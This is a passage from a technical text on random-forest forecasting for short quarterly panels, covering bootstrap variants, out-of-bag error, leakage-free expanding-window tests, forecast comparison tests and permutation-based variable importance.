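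Of 57 comparisons of average results, six showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about three. The average was lower with the constant number in two of the six and higher in four. These results give little reason to replace the ordinary bootstrap. Peng also found that results from three seeds could point in the wrong direction. On a data set of Boston house prices, the new method reduced the error of a second-stage model by 0.19 with the first seed, but increased it by an average of 0.21 over all 100 seeds.

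### Sampling blocks of time

The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive periods, called blocks. Three versions of it differ in where the blocks can start. For example, a forecaster might divide the 20 quarters into blocks of four and draw five blocks with replacement for each tree.

| Version | Possible blocks | Chance of leaving out quarter 10 | Chance of leaving out quarter 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
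| Non-overlapping: blocks start every four quarters | 5 | 33% | 33% |
| Moving: blocks start in any quarter that leaves room for four | 17 | 26% | 74% |
| Circular: blocks start in any quarter and wrap from the last to the first | 20 | 33% | 33% |

The moving version leaves the most recent quarter out of about 74% of the samples, because only one of the 17 blocks contains it. That is a drawback if recent data matter most. The circular version solves this by treating quarter 1 as following quarter 20. The non-overlapping version can produce only 126 different samples, which limits how much the trees can vary.

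In a panel, each block should contain every chain's rows for the chosen quarters. If the software instead cuts the stacked table into runs of four rows, a block can join the end of one chain's history to the start of another's. When one chain's row for a quarter is left out, other chains' rows for that quarter would also stay in the sample.

Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Random Forests for Time Series*, tested all three versions on electricity use in a university building. They trained forests on hourly data from January to October 2015, used November's data to choose the block length, and forecast December's electricity use 24 hours ahead. Block bootstraps reduced RMSE by up to 11% compared with the ordinary bootstrap. The best block length was about 24 hours, which matched both the horizon and the daily cycle. The improvement disappeared when they shuffled the training rows first,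 so it came from keeping neighbouring hours together.

Goehry and colleagues also forecast French electricity demand for April and October 2016, using daily data from 2015. The moving and circular block bootstraps beat the ordinary bootstrap in both months with blocks of 7, 14 and 21 days. They left out the non-overlapping version because it needed more data to produce consistent results. They recommend a block as long as the shortest seasonal cycle, or two to three times that. For quarterly sales, this means at least four quarters.

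The results were weaker on quarterly and monthly series from two forecasting competitions, M3 and M4. Block bootstraps had a lower percentage error than the ordinary bootstrap on 57% to 59% of 2,184 M3 series, but only 49% to 52% of 4,151 M4 series. These forests used only the date and the season as predictors, so the results may not apply to forests that use lagged values.

Some forecasters still prefer the ordinary bootstrap. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of current-quarter growth in Singapore, used it because its forecasts were only one step ahead and block sampling would have made the data harder to handle. The study left open whether block sampling would have been worth the added difficulty.

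### Leaving out whole quarters or whole chains

A simpler fix is to draw whole quarters with replacement, as described earlier for limiting overfitting to common shocks. A tree that leaves out quarter 12 then leaves out all 12 chains' rows for that quarter, so it cannot learn about that quarter's shock from another chain. But there is still an 89% chance that the tree's sample contains quarter 11 or 13.

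The forecaster can remove that link too by predicting quarter 12 only with trees that also left out both neighbours. About 3.9% of trees qualify, or 19 out of 500, so this needs a larger forest. With 5,000 trees, about 194 qualify, slightly more than an ordinary OOB prediction uses in a forest of 500.

Testing each quarter using only trees that were not trained on related quarters becomes impractical when outcomes overlap. At a horizon of four quarters, a tree must leave out the target quarter and the three on each side, and only about one tree in 8,000 does. It is easier to remove those seven quarters from the data and grow a separate forest for each target quarter. That leaves only ten of the 17 quarters for training, so this method may overstate the error of a forest trained on all 17.

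Drawing whole chains with replacement leaves out about four of the 12 chains per tree. The resulting error measures how well the forest predicts an unfamiliar chain in quarters for which it already has other chains' results. A retailer might use this to assess predictions for a competitor with missing figures, but it gives little indication of how well the forest will predict next quarter's sales.

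All of these versions still train trees on quarters after the one they predict. For time series, *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) recommends training on the oldest rows and testing on the newest. Expanding-window tests repeat this split at successive dates.

### The autoregressive-sieve bootstrap

Block bootstraps reuse pieces of the actual history. The autoregressive-sieve bootstrap instead invents a new history for each tree. Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest*, describe four steps for a single series:

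1. Fit an autoregression and keep its errors.
2. Subtract the average error from each one if the autoregression has no constant.
3. Draw errors at random, with replacement.
4. Build an artificial series from the fitted coefficients and the drawn errors, then train a tree on it.

The artificial series follows

$$y_t^* = \hat\mu + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\hat\phi_j\,(y_{t-j}^* - \hat\mu) + e_t^*$$

where μ̂ is the average of the series, the φ̂ terms are the fitted coefficients, p is the number of lags and e* is a randomly drawn error. For example, if the average growth rate is 2%, the coefficient on one lag is 0.5, last quarter's artificial growth was 4% and the drawn error is −1 point, this quarter's artificial growth is 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 1, or 2%.

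Fokam and colleagues compared this method with the ordinary bootstrap, four block bootstraps and a plain autoregression. They simulated 25 processes, each at lengths of 100, 500 and 1,000 observations, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. The processes ranged from simple autoregressions to series with changing volatility. The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 is best and 7 is worst.

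| Method | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoregression | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Forest, autoregressive sieve | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Forest, ordinary bootstrap | 4.72 | 4.43 |
| Forest, circular blocks | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Forest, moving blocks | 5.17 | 5.24 |
| Forest, non-overlapping blocks | 5.18 | 5.29 |
| Forest, blocks of varying length | 5.17 | 5.57 |

The sieve forest's median squared error was lower than the other forests', by up to 13% one step ahead and up to 16% five steps ahead. The block bootstraps did no better than the ordinary one. Fokam and colleagues' simulated series had no seasonal pattern, so they suggest that block sampling suits seasonal data like the electricity series.

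These results give little reason to use a forest. The sieve forest did well because its training data came from an autoregression, and the plain autoregression did slightly better with far less work. Most of the simulated processes were also linear, which favoured both methods. A sieve forest might be more useful when it includes other predictors, but the experiments did not test this. For the retail panel, the forecaster would also need to draw the errors for all 12 chains together from the same quarter, or the artificial histories would lose the shocks the chains share.

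The sieve bootstrap does not fix OOB error either. Each tree trains on an artificial series, so there are no left-out rows in the usual sense, and the autoregression that generated the series was fitted to the whole history. Goehry and colleagues and Fokam and colleagues both measured forecast accuracy, not the accuracy of OOB error. A block bootstrap that improves forecasts could still have an OOB error that is too low.

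### What the consistency theorem assumes

*Random Forests for Time-Dependent Processes* (Goehry, 2020) proves that a forest's predictions can approach the true relationship even when observations depend on one another. The proof covers a single series in which the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows (β-mixing). It assumes that each tree's rows are drawn without replacement and that the trees stop growing early. Its other assumptions are hard for a sales panel to meet.

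| Assumption | How a panel can violate it |
|---|---|
| The data behave the same way throughout (stationarity) | Sales grow, or chains move their trade online |
| Dependence fades as rows get further apart in time | One chain always grows faster than the rest |
| Errors are independent | Chains share a recession, or four-quarter outcomes overlap |
| Each predictor has a separate effect, and the effects add up | A price cut raises sales more when unemployment is high |
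| Predictors are evenly spread and unrelated to one another | Lags of persistent sales move together |

Growth rates and chain averages can reduce the first two problems. The last one affects almost any forest with several lags of a persistent series.

The theorem also shows how dependence limits the size of trees. If dependence fades in proportion to 1/m^r, where m is the number of periods between rows, the number of final groups must grow more slowly than

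$$\frac{a^{\,r/(1+r)}}{(\log a)^9}$$

where a is the number of rows per tree. A smaller r means more lasting dependence and requires fewer groups. The formula cannot give a setting for a short panel, though. With 240 rows, the denominator is about 4.5 million, so the limit is far below one group. The useful lesson is that related rows call for shallower trees.

Goehry and colleagues had not proved a similar result for their block versions by 2023. The theorem also does not justify using OOB error in a panel, because a consistent forest can still have left-out rows that share shocks with its training data. Ramosaj and Pauly's proof for OOB error assumes independent rows.

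### Where out-of-bag error remains useful

OOB error is still a good way to check whether a forest has enough trees. The forecaster plots it against the number of trees and stops adding trees when the curve is flat. *To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (2017) uses such curves to compare forests of different sizes. Common shocks can make the whole curve too low, but it still flattens when additional trees stop making a difference.

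The curve slightly overstates the error of small forests, because each OOB prediction averages only about 37% of the trees. In the earlier example, with a single-tree variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.3 between trees, the variance is 1.23 for a forest of 100 trees and about 1.28 for its OOB predictions. With 500 trees, the variances are 1.21 and 1.22.

Using OOB error to choose other settings is riskier. Smaller final groups make it easier for a tree to match a left-out row with other chains' rows from the same quarter, so choosing the minimum node size by OOB error tends to give a value that is too small. For the same reason, predictors that identify the quarter, such as the date or national unemployment, can look better than they are. Drawing whole quarters reduces this problem but does not remove it.

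Even with independent rows, the lowest OOB error among many settings is likely to be low partly by luck. After correcting for class sizes, Janitza and Hornung found that the lowest OOB error across values of mtry was clearly too low in a simulation with 20 rows and 1,000 predictors. Growing a new forest with the chosen mtry and reporting its OOB error removed most of that bias.

A poor OOB error can still be informative in a panel. If a forest cannot beat the average outcome when it has data from the quarter it is predicting and the quarters on either side, it is unlikely to do better on a future quarter. The forecaster can then simplify the model or change the predictors before running a full forecasting test.

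## Testing forecasts without using the future

Leakage means training or testing a model with information that a real forecaster would not have had. In most panels, it makes out-of-bag error too low, and it does the same to error measured on a random fifth of the rows held back as a test set. To find out how well a forest forecasts, the forecaster has to split the data by date.

### Four ways to split a panel

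Leakage across time occurs when the training data include periods that a real forecast could not have used. For example, a forest might train on 11 chains' sales for quarter 18 and then predict the twelfth chain's sales for the same quarter. Leakage across units occurs when the same unit, or a very similar one, appears in both the training and the test data. Cerqua and colleagues compare four ways of splitting a panel.

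| Split | What training and test data share | Leakage | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Most units and all periods | Across time and units | Neither task |
| Random units | All periods | Across time | Filling in missing units |
| Random groups of units, such as whole states | All periods | Across time | Filling in missing units when neighbours are alike |
| By date | All units | Across units | Forecasting |

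A retailer forecasting the same 12 chains can use their histories, so leakage across units does no harm. A statistical office that measures prices only in large cities and wants estimates for small towns in the same years can use every period, but it has to test the model on towns left out of training. Forecasting a chain outside those 12 would require a split by both chain and date.

Predictors from the same period as the outcome can leak future information even when the data are split by date, so Cerqua and colleagues recommend using only lagged or unchanging predictors for forecasting.

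### An experiment on US counties

Cerqua and colleagues measured the effects of leakage with 480 models of 3,058 US counties, using data from 2000 to 2019. One task was to predict whether a county would have a recession, which they defined as a fall in income per person over the year. They scored these predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen county that had a recession a higher risk than a randomly chosen county that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

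Forests with leakage across time had an average AUC of 0.759, and forests without it averaged 0.708. For 2009, during the Great Recession, the average was 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without it, so the forests without leakage ranked the counties slightly worse than guessing would have.

The detailed results suggest that the random split caused most of the 2009 gap. With lagged predictors only, forests averaged 0.75 when Cerqua and colleagues split the rows at random and 0.44 when they split by date. Adding same-year predictors while still splitting by date raised the average only to 0.48. The comparison is not entirely even, because some of the random splits had 4,710 test rows, more than the number of counties, so they must have included years other than 2009.

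Logistic regression, a classical method for yes-or-no outcomes, scored between 0.59 and 0.66 for 2009 without leakage. It did worse than guessing on the later test years, 2016 to 2019, so the 2009 result is weak evidence for preferring it.

The other task was to predict income per person itself. The table shows the forests' mean squared error when they used only lagged predictors. Each range covers two test set sizes.

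| Test | Past income as a predictor | Random rows | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Yes | 0.056–0.058 | 0.091–0.092 |
| 2009 | No | 0.104–0.108 | 0.111–0.114 |
| All years | Yes | 0.052–0.054 | 0.047–0.048 |
| All years | No | 0.111–0.112 | 0.130 |

With past income as a predictor, the error for 2009 was almost 40% lower under the random split than under the split by date. Over all years, the random split gave a slightly higher error, probably because the split by date tested only 2016 to 2019, when incomes were easier to predict. A random split can therefore seem harmless in calm years but still understate a forest's error in a recession.

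Leakage across units had a smaller effect. Cerqua and colleagues used forests to fill in missing counties and got an AUC of about 0.75 when they held back random counties and 0.71 when they held back whole states. Predicting random counties was easier because the training data included their neighbours.

This panel is short but has 3,058 counties, about 255 times as many units as the 12 chains in the retail panel. The direction of the bias should be similar with 12 chains, but its size could be quite different. The 2009 recession is also a single event, no matter how many counties the panel includes.

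### An expanding-window test for the retail panel

An expanding-window test repeatedly trains the model on all data up to a date and forecasts what follows. In the retail panel, outcomes run from quarter 5 to quarter 24. Suppose the forecaster makes the first forecast at the end of quarter 12.

1. Take only the figures published by that date.
2. Prepare the data using those figures alone. This includes calculating chain averages, filling gaps and selecting predictors.
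3. Choose the forest's settings within the window, for example by training on outcomes up to quarter 10 and comparing forecasts for quarters 11 and 12.
4. Retrain on every row with a known outcome, then forecast.
5. Move forward one quarter and repeat the whole procedure, for the forest and for every method it competes with.

| | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows for the first forecast | 96 | 60 |
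| Training rows for the last forecast | 228 | 156 |
| Quarters forecast | 13 to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| Forecast dates | 12 | 9 |

Direct forecasts at longer horizons need a gap between the training rows and the row being forecast. At the end of quarter 12, the forecaster uses sales from quarters 9 to 12 to forecast quarter 16. The latest usable training row for each chain has sales from quarters 5 to 8 as its lags and sales in quarter 12 as its outcome. The next three rows have outcomes in quarters 13 to 15, which nobody knows yet. A program that trains on every row before the one being forecast would include those three rows by mistake.

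Step 2 is also easy to get wrong. If the forecaster picks the ten predictors most correlated with sales over all 24 quarters, every later forecast uses information from the future, even if the rest of the test is sound. Cerqua and colleagues note that the time-series splitting functions in R's caret package and in scikit-learn do not suit panels. If a table lists one chain after another, scikit-learn's function would split the data by chain instead of by date.

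Starting the test later gives the forest more training data but leaves fewer forecasts to judge it by. With a one-quarter horizon, starting at the end of quarter 16 would raise the smallest training set from 96 rows to 144 but leave only eight forecast dates.

A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest quarter each time it adds a new one. This helps when old relationships no longer hold. But Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, explained that data from before a change can still improve forecasts, because the reduction in variance may outweigh the added bias. An eight-quarter rolling window would limit the retail forest to 96 rows at every date, so an expanding window is the safer default for such a short panel. If relationships seem to have changed, the forecaster can average forecasts from windows of different lengths, which Rossi reported had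 worked well in simulations.

The benchmark should be retrained as often as the forest. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, forecast the daily volatility of 1,445 US stocks. When refitted every day on about two and a half years of data, a linear regression on volatility over the past day, week and month beat forests and other machine learning methods. Refitting it every two days instead made it noticeably less accurate. They argued that some earlier studies had found machine learning more accurate because those studies fitted the linear model poorly. Their best window length does not apply to quarterly panels, but an autoregression takes almost no time to refit, so it can easily be kept up to date.

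### Data as first published

Official figures often change after they are first published. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) gives the example of US output growth in the first quarter of 2022, which was first published as −1.4%, then revised to −1.5% and later to −1.6%. A test that uses the final figure gives the model information that forecasters lacked at the time.

Agyekum and Obese trained the same inflation models on first-published and on revised US data, then scored both against revised inflation. They required at least 60 months of training data before the first forecast. Using first-published data raised the random forest's RMSE by 2% for forecasts three months ahead and 6% for twelve months ahead, but lowered it by 3% for six months ahead. None of these differences was statistically significant.

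A linear regression on the same nine predictors had a 22% higher RMSE twelve months ahead with first-published data. Part of this difference may be an artefact of comparing figures with different base years, which probably explains why the study reports revisions to annual output growth of up to 15 percentage points. A forecaster can avoid this by calculating each growth rate from a single dated copy of the data.

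The forecaster also has to choose which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, repeated a 2010 evaluation of professional forecasts of US output growth, covering 1985 to 2007. For the current quarter, the professionals' RMSE was 19% lower than an autoregression's against first-published growth, and 12% lower against figures published a quarter later. A retailer that orders stock should score forecasts against actual sales, including any corrections. It should also save a dated copy of the predictors every quarter, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

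### Picking the best of many models

A test with no leakage can still give a misleading result if the forecaster tries many predictors, lags and settings and reports the forest with the lowest test error. That choice fits the noise in the test quarters, and averaging trees does not prevent this.

Three values of mtry, three minimum node sizes and two lag lengths already make 18 forests. Suppose that all of them are equally good, with a true mean squared error of 1. Each makes one forecast per date, such as the chains' combined sales. The errors are normally distributed and independent across dates, but any two forests' errors on the same date have a correlation of ρ. The lowest measured error among K models over P dates then falls below 1 by about

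$$c_K\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho^2)}{P}}$$

where c_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 models and 1.82 for 18. With 12 dates and a correlation of 0.9, the square root is 0.178. The best of the 18 forests therefore has an average measured error of about 1 − 1.82 × 0.178, or 0.68. Its RMSE looks about 18% lower than it really is.

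| Equally good models tried | Apparent reduction in mean squared error, 12 dates | Apparent reduction, 48 dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 27% | 14% |
| 18 | 32% | 16% |
| 50 | 40% | 20% |

Forests that differ only in their settings usually make similar errors. When those errors have a correlation of 0.99, the best of 18 forests appears to reduce error by about 10%. Trying different predictors or transformations makes the errors less alike, so the best result becomes more misleading.

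Choosing the settings inside each window solves most of this problem. The choice may still be poor, especially when it depends on two quarters of data, but it doesn't use the quarter being forecast. The test then measures the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. This is no longer true if the forecaster looks at the final results, adds another predictor and runs the test again, so it is worth recording every version tried, including the failures.

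Researchers can overfit collectively in the same way, by publishing the predictors that happened to work. Rossi cited a 2008 study of US stock returns, which found that most models that had forecast well in earlier decades later did worse than the historical average. Markets may have changed, and some of the original successes may have been luck.

### Judging a difference over 12 dates

Even when the forecaster compares only two models, chosen in advance, one can win by chance. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Because the chains share shocks, the forecaster first averages each model's squared errors across chains for each date, then subtracts the forest's average from the autoregression's, so 144 forecasts give 12 differences.

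The test statistic divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/P}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

Here P is the number of forecast dates, h is the horizon, γ̂₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ̂_k is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The covariances are needed because forecasts several quarters ahead overlap. In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction for small samples, which multiplies the statistic by

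$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the earlier example, the forest had an RMSE of 4.5 million and the autoregression 5 million. The average difference in squared error is 25 − 20.25, or 4.75. If the errors are normal and have a correlation of 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of about 21. Over 12 quarters, the standard error is about 6 and the statistic is 0.79, or 0.76 after the correction. It would have to exceed 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level. The forecaster would need about 77 quarters of forecasts, or 19 years, for the same 10% improvement to be significant.

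Shin and Schor's simulations show similar limits in their smallest samples, which had 25 forecast dates. The corrected test was meant to find a difference between equally accurate models 5% of the time. It did so 4% to 5% of the time for forecasts one period ahead, 6% to 8% for three periods and about 13% for twelve. It also missed most real differences. In one comparison of forecasts one period ahead, it detected the better model 89% of the time with 1,000 dates but only 7% with 25, even after an adjustment for false alarms.

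Newer versions of the test account for the error in V̂. One of them, the equal-weighted cosine test, had a false alarm rate of about 4% to 6% with 25 dates, even for forecasts twelve periods ahead. With 12 dates, its standard settings would require a statistic above 4.3, so it would rarely find a difference. Shin and Schor also compared professional forecasts with a simple benchmark over 40 quarters. The original and corrected tests found a significant difference, but none of the four newer alternatives did.

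Four-quarter forecasts are even harder to judge. With nine dates, the correction reduces the statistic by 39%, and V̂ can even be negative. The test also assumes that the forecaster chose both models beforehand, so a significant result for the best of 18 forests is much weaker evidence than it appears.

A very poor benchmark can make the test less reliable. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) showed that the test loses power when differences in squared error persist over time. With strong enough persistence, the test detects differences that do not exist. This can happen when a naive benchmark misses in the same direction for many periods. In the paper's example, the test failed to show that an autoregression forecast euro-area inflation better than a constant 2%, even at short horizons where the autoregression was more accurate. It can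 therefore be harder to show that a forest beats a bad benchmark than to show that it beats a fairly good one.

### When the better model changes

Even with many more forecasts, a few unusual periods can dominate the average. In Agyekum and Obese's study, gradient boosting had a 35% lower RMSE than a standard regression on inflation and unemployment when forecasting six months ahead, but the difference across 206 monthly forecasts was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.097). Forecast errors rose sharply during the inflation surge that began in 2021, which means much of the evidence came from one episode.

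Average errors can also hide changes over time in which model forecasts better. Rossi compared two forecasts of the pound–dollar exchange rate, using monthly data starting in 1973. One assumed no change and the other used the difference between the two countries' interest rates. Their mean squared errors were almost identical, at 0.0245 and 0.0249, and ordinary tests found no significant difference. The interest-rate model had forecast better in the mid-1980s but lost that advantage later.

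Rossi found this with a fluctuation test, which compares the models in a series of rolling windows and uses a stricter threshold than a single test because there are many windows. With only 12 forecast dates, each window would contain too few forecasts to be useful. The retailer can instead plot the difference in squared error for each quarter and check how much of the forest's lead comes from any one quarter. In the example above, an average lead of 4.75 adds up to 57 over 12 quarters. If one quarter contributed 70, the other 11 would add up to -13, meaning the autoregression did better over those quarters combined.

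## Variable importance in short, correlated data

After a forest forecasts well in an expanding-window test, the forecaster usually wants to know which predictors it used. For example, a retailer might be deciding whether to keep paying for regional unemployment figures. Forest software gives each predictor a variable importance score, which shows how much the forest used that predictor, not whether the predictor causes the outcome.

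*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of hospitals, where those with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates. A forest could therefore use complications to predict deaths. But the correlation disappears after accounting for how ill the patients were, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. Similarly, a chain may cut its prices when it expects weak sales. Price cuts would then predict low sales and get a high importance score, but avoiding them would not necessarily raise sales.

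### The two standard measures

Impurity importance adds up how much the splits on a predictor reduce squared error in the training data. For predictor j, it is

$$\text{Impurity}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{s \,\in\, \text{splits of tree } b \text{ on } j} \frac{n_s}{n}\,\text{gain}_s$$

where n_s is the number of rows in the group that split s divides, n is the number of rows in the tree's sample, and the gain is the reduction in variance defined earlier. In the artificial series that repeats 10, 20, 5 and 15, the first split on lag 1 reduces the variance by 25. The two splits below it each remove 6.25 from half of the rows, which adds another 6.25. Lag 1 therefore has an importance of 31.25, the whole variance of the outcomes.

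If a tree keeps splitting until every final group has identical outcomes, its impurity importances add up to the variance of its training outcomes. This is true even if the outcomes are pure noise, so a high impurity importance does not show that a predictor helps with forecasting.

Permutation importance measures how much the out-of-bag error rises when the forecaster shuffles a predictor's values between rows:

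$$\text{Permutation}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|R_b|}\sum_{i \in R_b}\Bigl[\bigl(y_i - T_b(x_i^{\text{shuffled } j})\bigr)^2 - \bigl(y_i - T_b(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here R_b is the set of rows left out of tree b's training sample. Shuffling keeps the predictor's values but breaks their connection with the outcome. A useless predictor should score about zero, though its score can be slightly negative by chance.

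For a linear regression fitted by least squares, a predictor's expected permutation importance on the training data is 2β² times its variance, where β is its coefficient. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use this result as a reference point for more flexible models. For example, if last quarter's growth has a coefficient of 0.8 and a variance of 4, shuffling it raises the mean squared error by 2 × 0.64 × 4 = 5.12 on average. The factor of 2 appears because the original value and the shuffled one both vary.

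Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, found that packages commonly calculate permutation importance in three ways. The R packages randomForest and ranger measure each tree's error on its out-of-bag rows, as in the formula above. Scikit-learn measures the whole forest's error on separate test data. The package randomForestSRC uses the whole forest's out-of-bag error. With independent predictors and plenty of data, randomForestSRC's scores are half as large as the others', so forecasters should not compare scores across packages.

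The randomForest package also divides each score by its standard deviation by default. The unscaled scores are safer. Bénard and colleagues warn that scaling can give a useless predictor a high score, because its unscaled score and its standard deviation are both close to zero.

### Predictors with many possible split points

A tree keeps the best split it finds, so a predictor with many possible splits has more chances to fit the noise. A yes-or-no predictor has one possible split, a predictor with four unordered categories has seven, and a numeric predictor with 240 different values has 239.

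Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured this effect in 1,000 simulated data sets of 120 rows each. Each data set had a yes-or-no outcome, one continuous predictor and four categorical predictors with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the predictors was related to the outcome, impurity importance still strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged about zero for every predictor, but it varied most for the one with 20 categories, so that predictor could easily rank first in a single data set.

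They then made the two-category predictor informative. The table shows how often it had the highest permutation importance of the five predictors. Choosing a predictor at random would be right 20% of the time.

| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | randomForest | cforest, without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

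The alternative, cforest, chooses the predictor for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It worked best when each tree's sample contained no repeated rows, because repeated rows exaggerate chance patterns. Impurity importance failed to identify the informative predictor even when its effect was strongest.

In the retail panel, each lag of sales can have up to 240 different values, national unemployment has at most 20, and the column for whether a chain delivers to homes has two. Impurity importance will therefore tend to rank the lags too high and the delivery column too low. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduces a correction for this bias that also works for regression forests and takes little extra time.

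The correction does not address common shocks, which distort permutation importance as well as out-of-bag error. The date, for example, can look important because it helps trees use other chains' results from the same quarter to predict left-out rows. But every future quarter falls beyond the last cut point, so trees cannot use the date to tell future quarters apart. Calculating permutation importance on the later quarters of an expanding-window test avoids this problem, although 12 test quarters give noisy scores.

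### How neighbouring lags share importance

Suppose a data set contains two identical copies of last quarter's growth and the forest relies on them equally. Each copy then has an effective coefficient of 0.4, instead of the 0.8 that a single copy would have. Shuffling one of the two changes the forecasts half as much as shuffling a single copy would, and because errors are squared, the mean squared error rises only a quarter as much.

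| What the forecaster shuffles | Rise in the forest's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The only copy | 5.12 |
| One of two copies | 1.28 |
| Both copies, each in a different order | 2.56 |
| Both copies, in the same order | 5.12 |

Both copies look unimportant, although the forecasts depend heavily on the information they contain. The figures in the table are based on the error of the whole forest. If each tree used only one of the copies, the tree-by-tree version in randomForest and ranger would give each copy a score of 2.56, half the original.

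Neighbouring lags of a persistent series are nearly identical. If a forest relied equally on four such lags, each would score about 0.32, a sixteenth of the 5.12 they would score together. An unemployment column with a score of 0.5 would then rank first out of five, even though past growth mattered ten times as much. The retailer could wrongly conclude that unemployment matters more than its own recent sales.

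Because correlated predictors share importance, a predictor that adds no information can also receive a high score. If each quarter's growth depends only on the previous quarter's, lag 2 is still correlated with the outcome through lag 1. When lag 1 is not among the candidates at a split, the tree will often split on lag 2 instead, especially when mtry is low. A high score for lag 2 therefore does not mean that growth two quarters ago has its own effect on current growth.

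A 2008 simulation by Strobl and colleagues shows how much correlation can favor a predictor that has no effect of its own. The outcome was a weighted sum of 12 predictors plus noise. The first four had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0, and any two of them had a correlation of 0.9. The next four had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent. The last four had weights of zero. Because the fourth predictor was correlated with the first three, its covariance with the outcome was 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2), or 10.8. The fifth had a covariance of −5. The fourth predictor therefore looked much better than the fifth as a tree's first split.

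Permutation importance was much too high for the four correlated predictors, especially when mtry was low. Splits further down a tree partly corrected this, because the tree had often already used the predictors that mattered.

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) seems to conflict with these results, showing that two predictors' importance can fall as the positive correlation between them rises. Whether importance rises or falls depends on what stays fixed. If two predictors with a variance of 1 each have a covariance of τ with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other, their coefficients are both τ/(1 + c). Raising c from 0 to 1 halves the coefficients and cuts the importance to a quarter, as in the example with two copies. Strobl and colleagues instead fixed the coefficients, so correlation increased each predictor's covariance with the outcome.

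*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, published in 2010, found that correlated predictors got a larger share of the importance when they were related to the outcome, but that the scores were unbiased when no predictor was. This can be useful in genetics, where high scores for several neighbouring markers help to locate a gene, but it is little help to a forecaster deciding how many lags to include.

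### Shuffling creates impossible rows

Shuffling one lag at a time also creates histories that could not have happened. Suppose a small grocer sold 10 million in each of the last two quarters and a fashion chain sold 50 million. After shuffling lag 1, the grocer's row may show sales of 10 million two quarters ago and 50 million last quarter. The training data contain nothing like this row, but the forest's prediction for it still counts towards the importance score.

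Hooker and Mentch explain how shuffling can make an irrelevant predictor appear important when it is correlated with a relevant one. In one of their examples, the outcome equals the first predictor plus a little noise. The second predictor is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. In nearly all of the 200 training rows, the two predictors are both low, both middling or both high. Shuffling the second predictor creates rows with a low first value and a high second value. Some trees group these with the low rows and others with the high rows, depending on which predictor they split on. The forecasts therefore change when the second predictor is shuffled, even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

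Another simulation used ten predictors and 2,000 rows. Five predictors had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation with each other of either 0 or 0.9. With no correlation, the forest ranked all ten correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above a predictor with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression kept the correct order because its fitted line also holds for unusual combinations of predictor values. In a version where the pair should have ranked below the other three, samples as small as 100 rows produced the wrong order even at modest correlations, which suggests that rankings from short panels may also be wrong.

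Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-predictor simulation and calculated the correct scores for what each predictor adds beyond the others. When the correlation increased from 0 to 0.9, the pair's correct scores fell from 0.167 to 0.033, but the forest's scores for the pair under ordinary shuffling rose.

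Shuffling a predictor can create unrealistic combinations of values, which may distort importance scores less for forests than for some other models. On Boston house prices, Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffling one predictor raised the mean squared error of a regression with interaction terms by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. When they prevented unrealistic combinations, the error rose by 0.72. The forest's scores changed much less, probably because a forest cannot predict a price outside the range of its training data.

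### Shuffling predictors together or within groups

The easiest way to handle correlated lags is to shuffle them all together, in the same order. Each row then receives another row's complete sales history, so the lags stay consistent with one another and the forest cannot use one lag to replace the information lost from another. Any averages or growth rates calculated from the same series should be shuffled with them. The result shows how much the forest relies on past sales, but not which quarter matters most.

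Shuffling a variable's values between rows can combine one chain's sales with the wrong economic conditions. It can also give two chains different national unemployment rates in the same quarter. For a national series, the forecaster should shuffle values by quarter instead of by row, which leaves only 20 values to shuffle in the full panel and 12 in the test data.

Conditional shuffling moves a predictor's values only between similar rows. Strobl and colleagues proposed the following method in 2008:

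1. Choose the predictors that are correlated with the one of interest. They used a correlation of at least 0.2.
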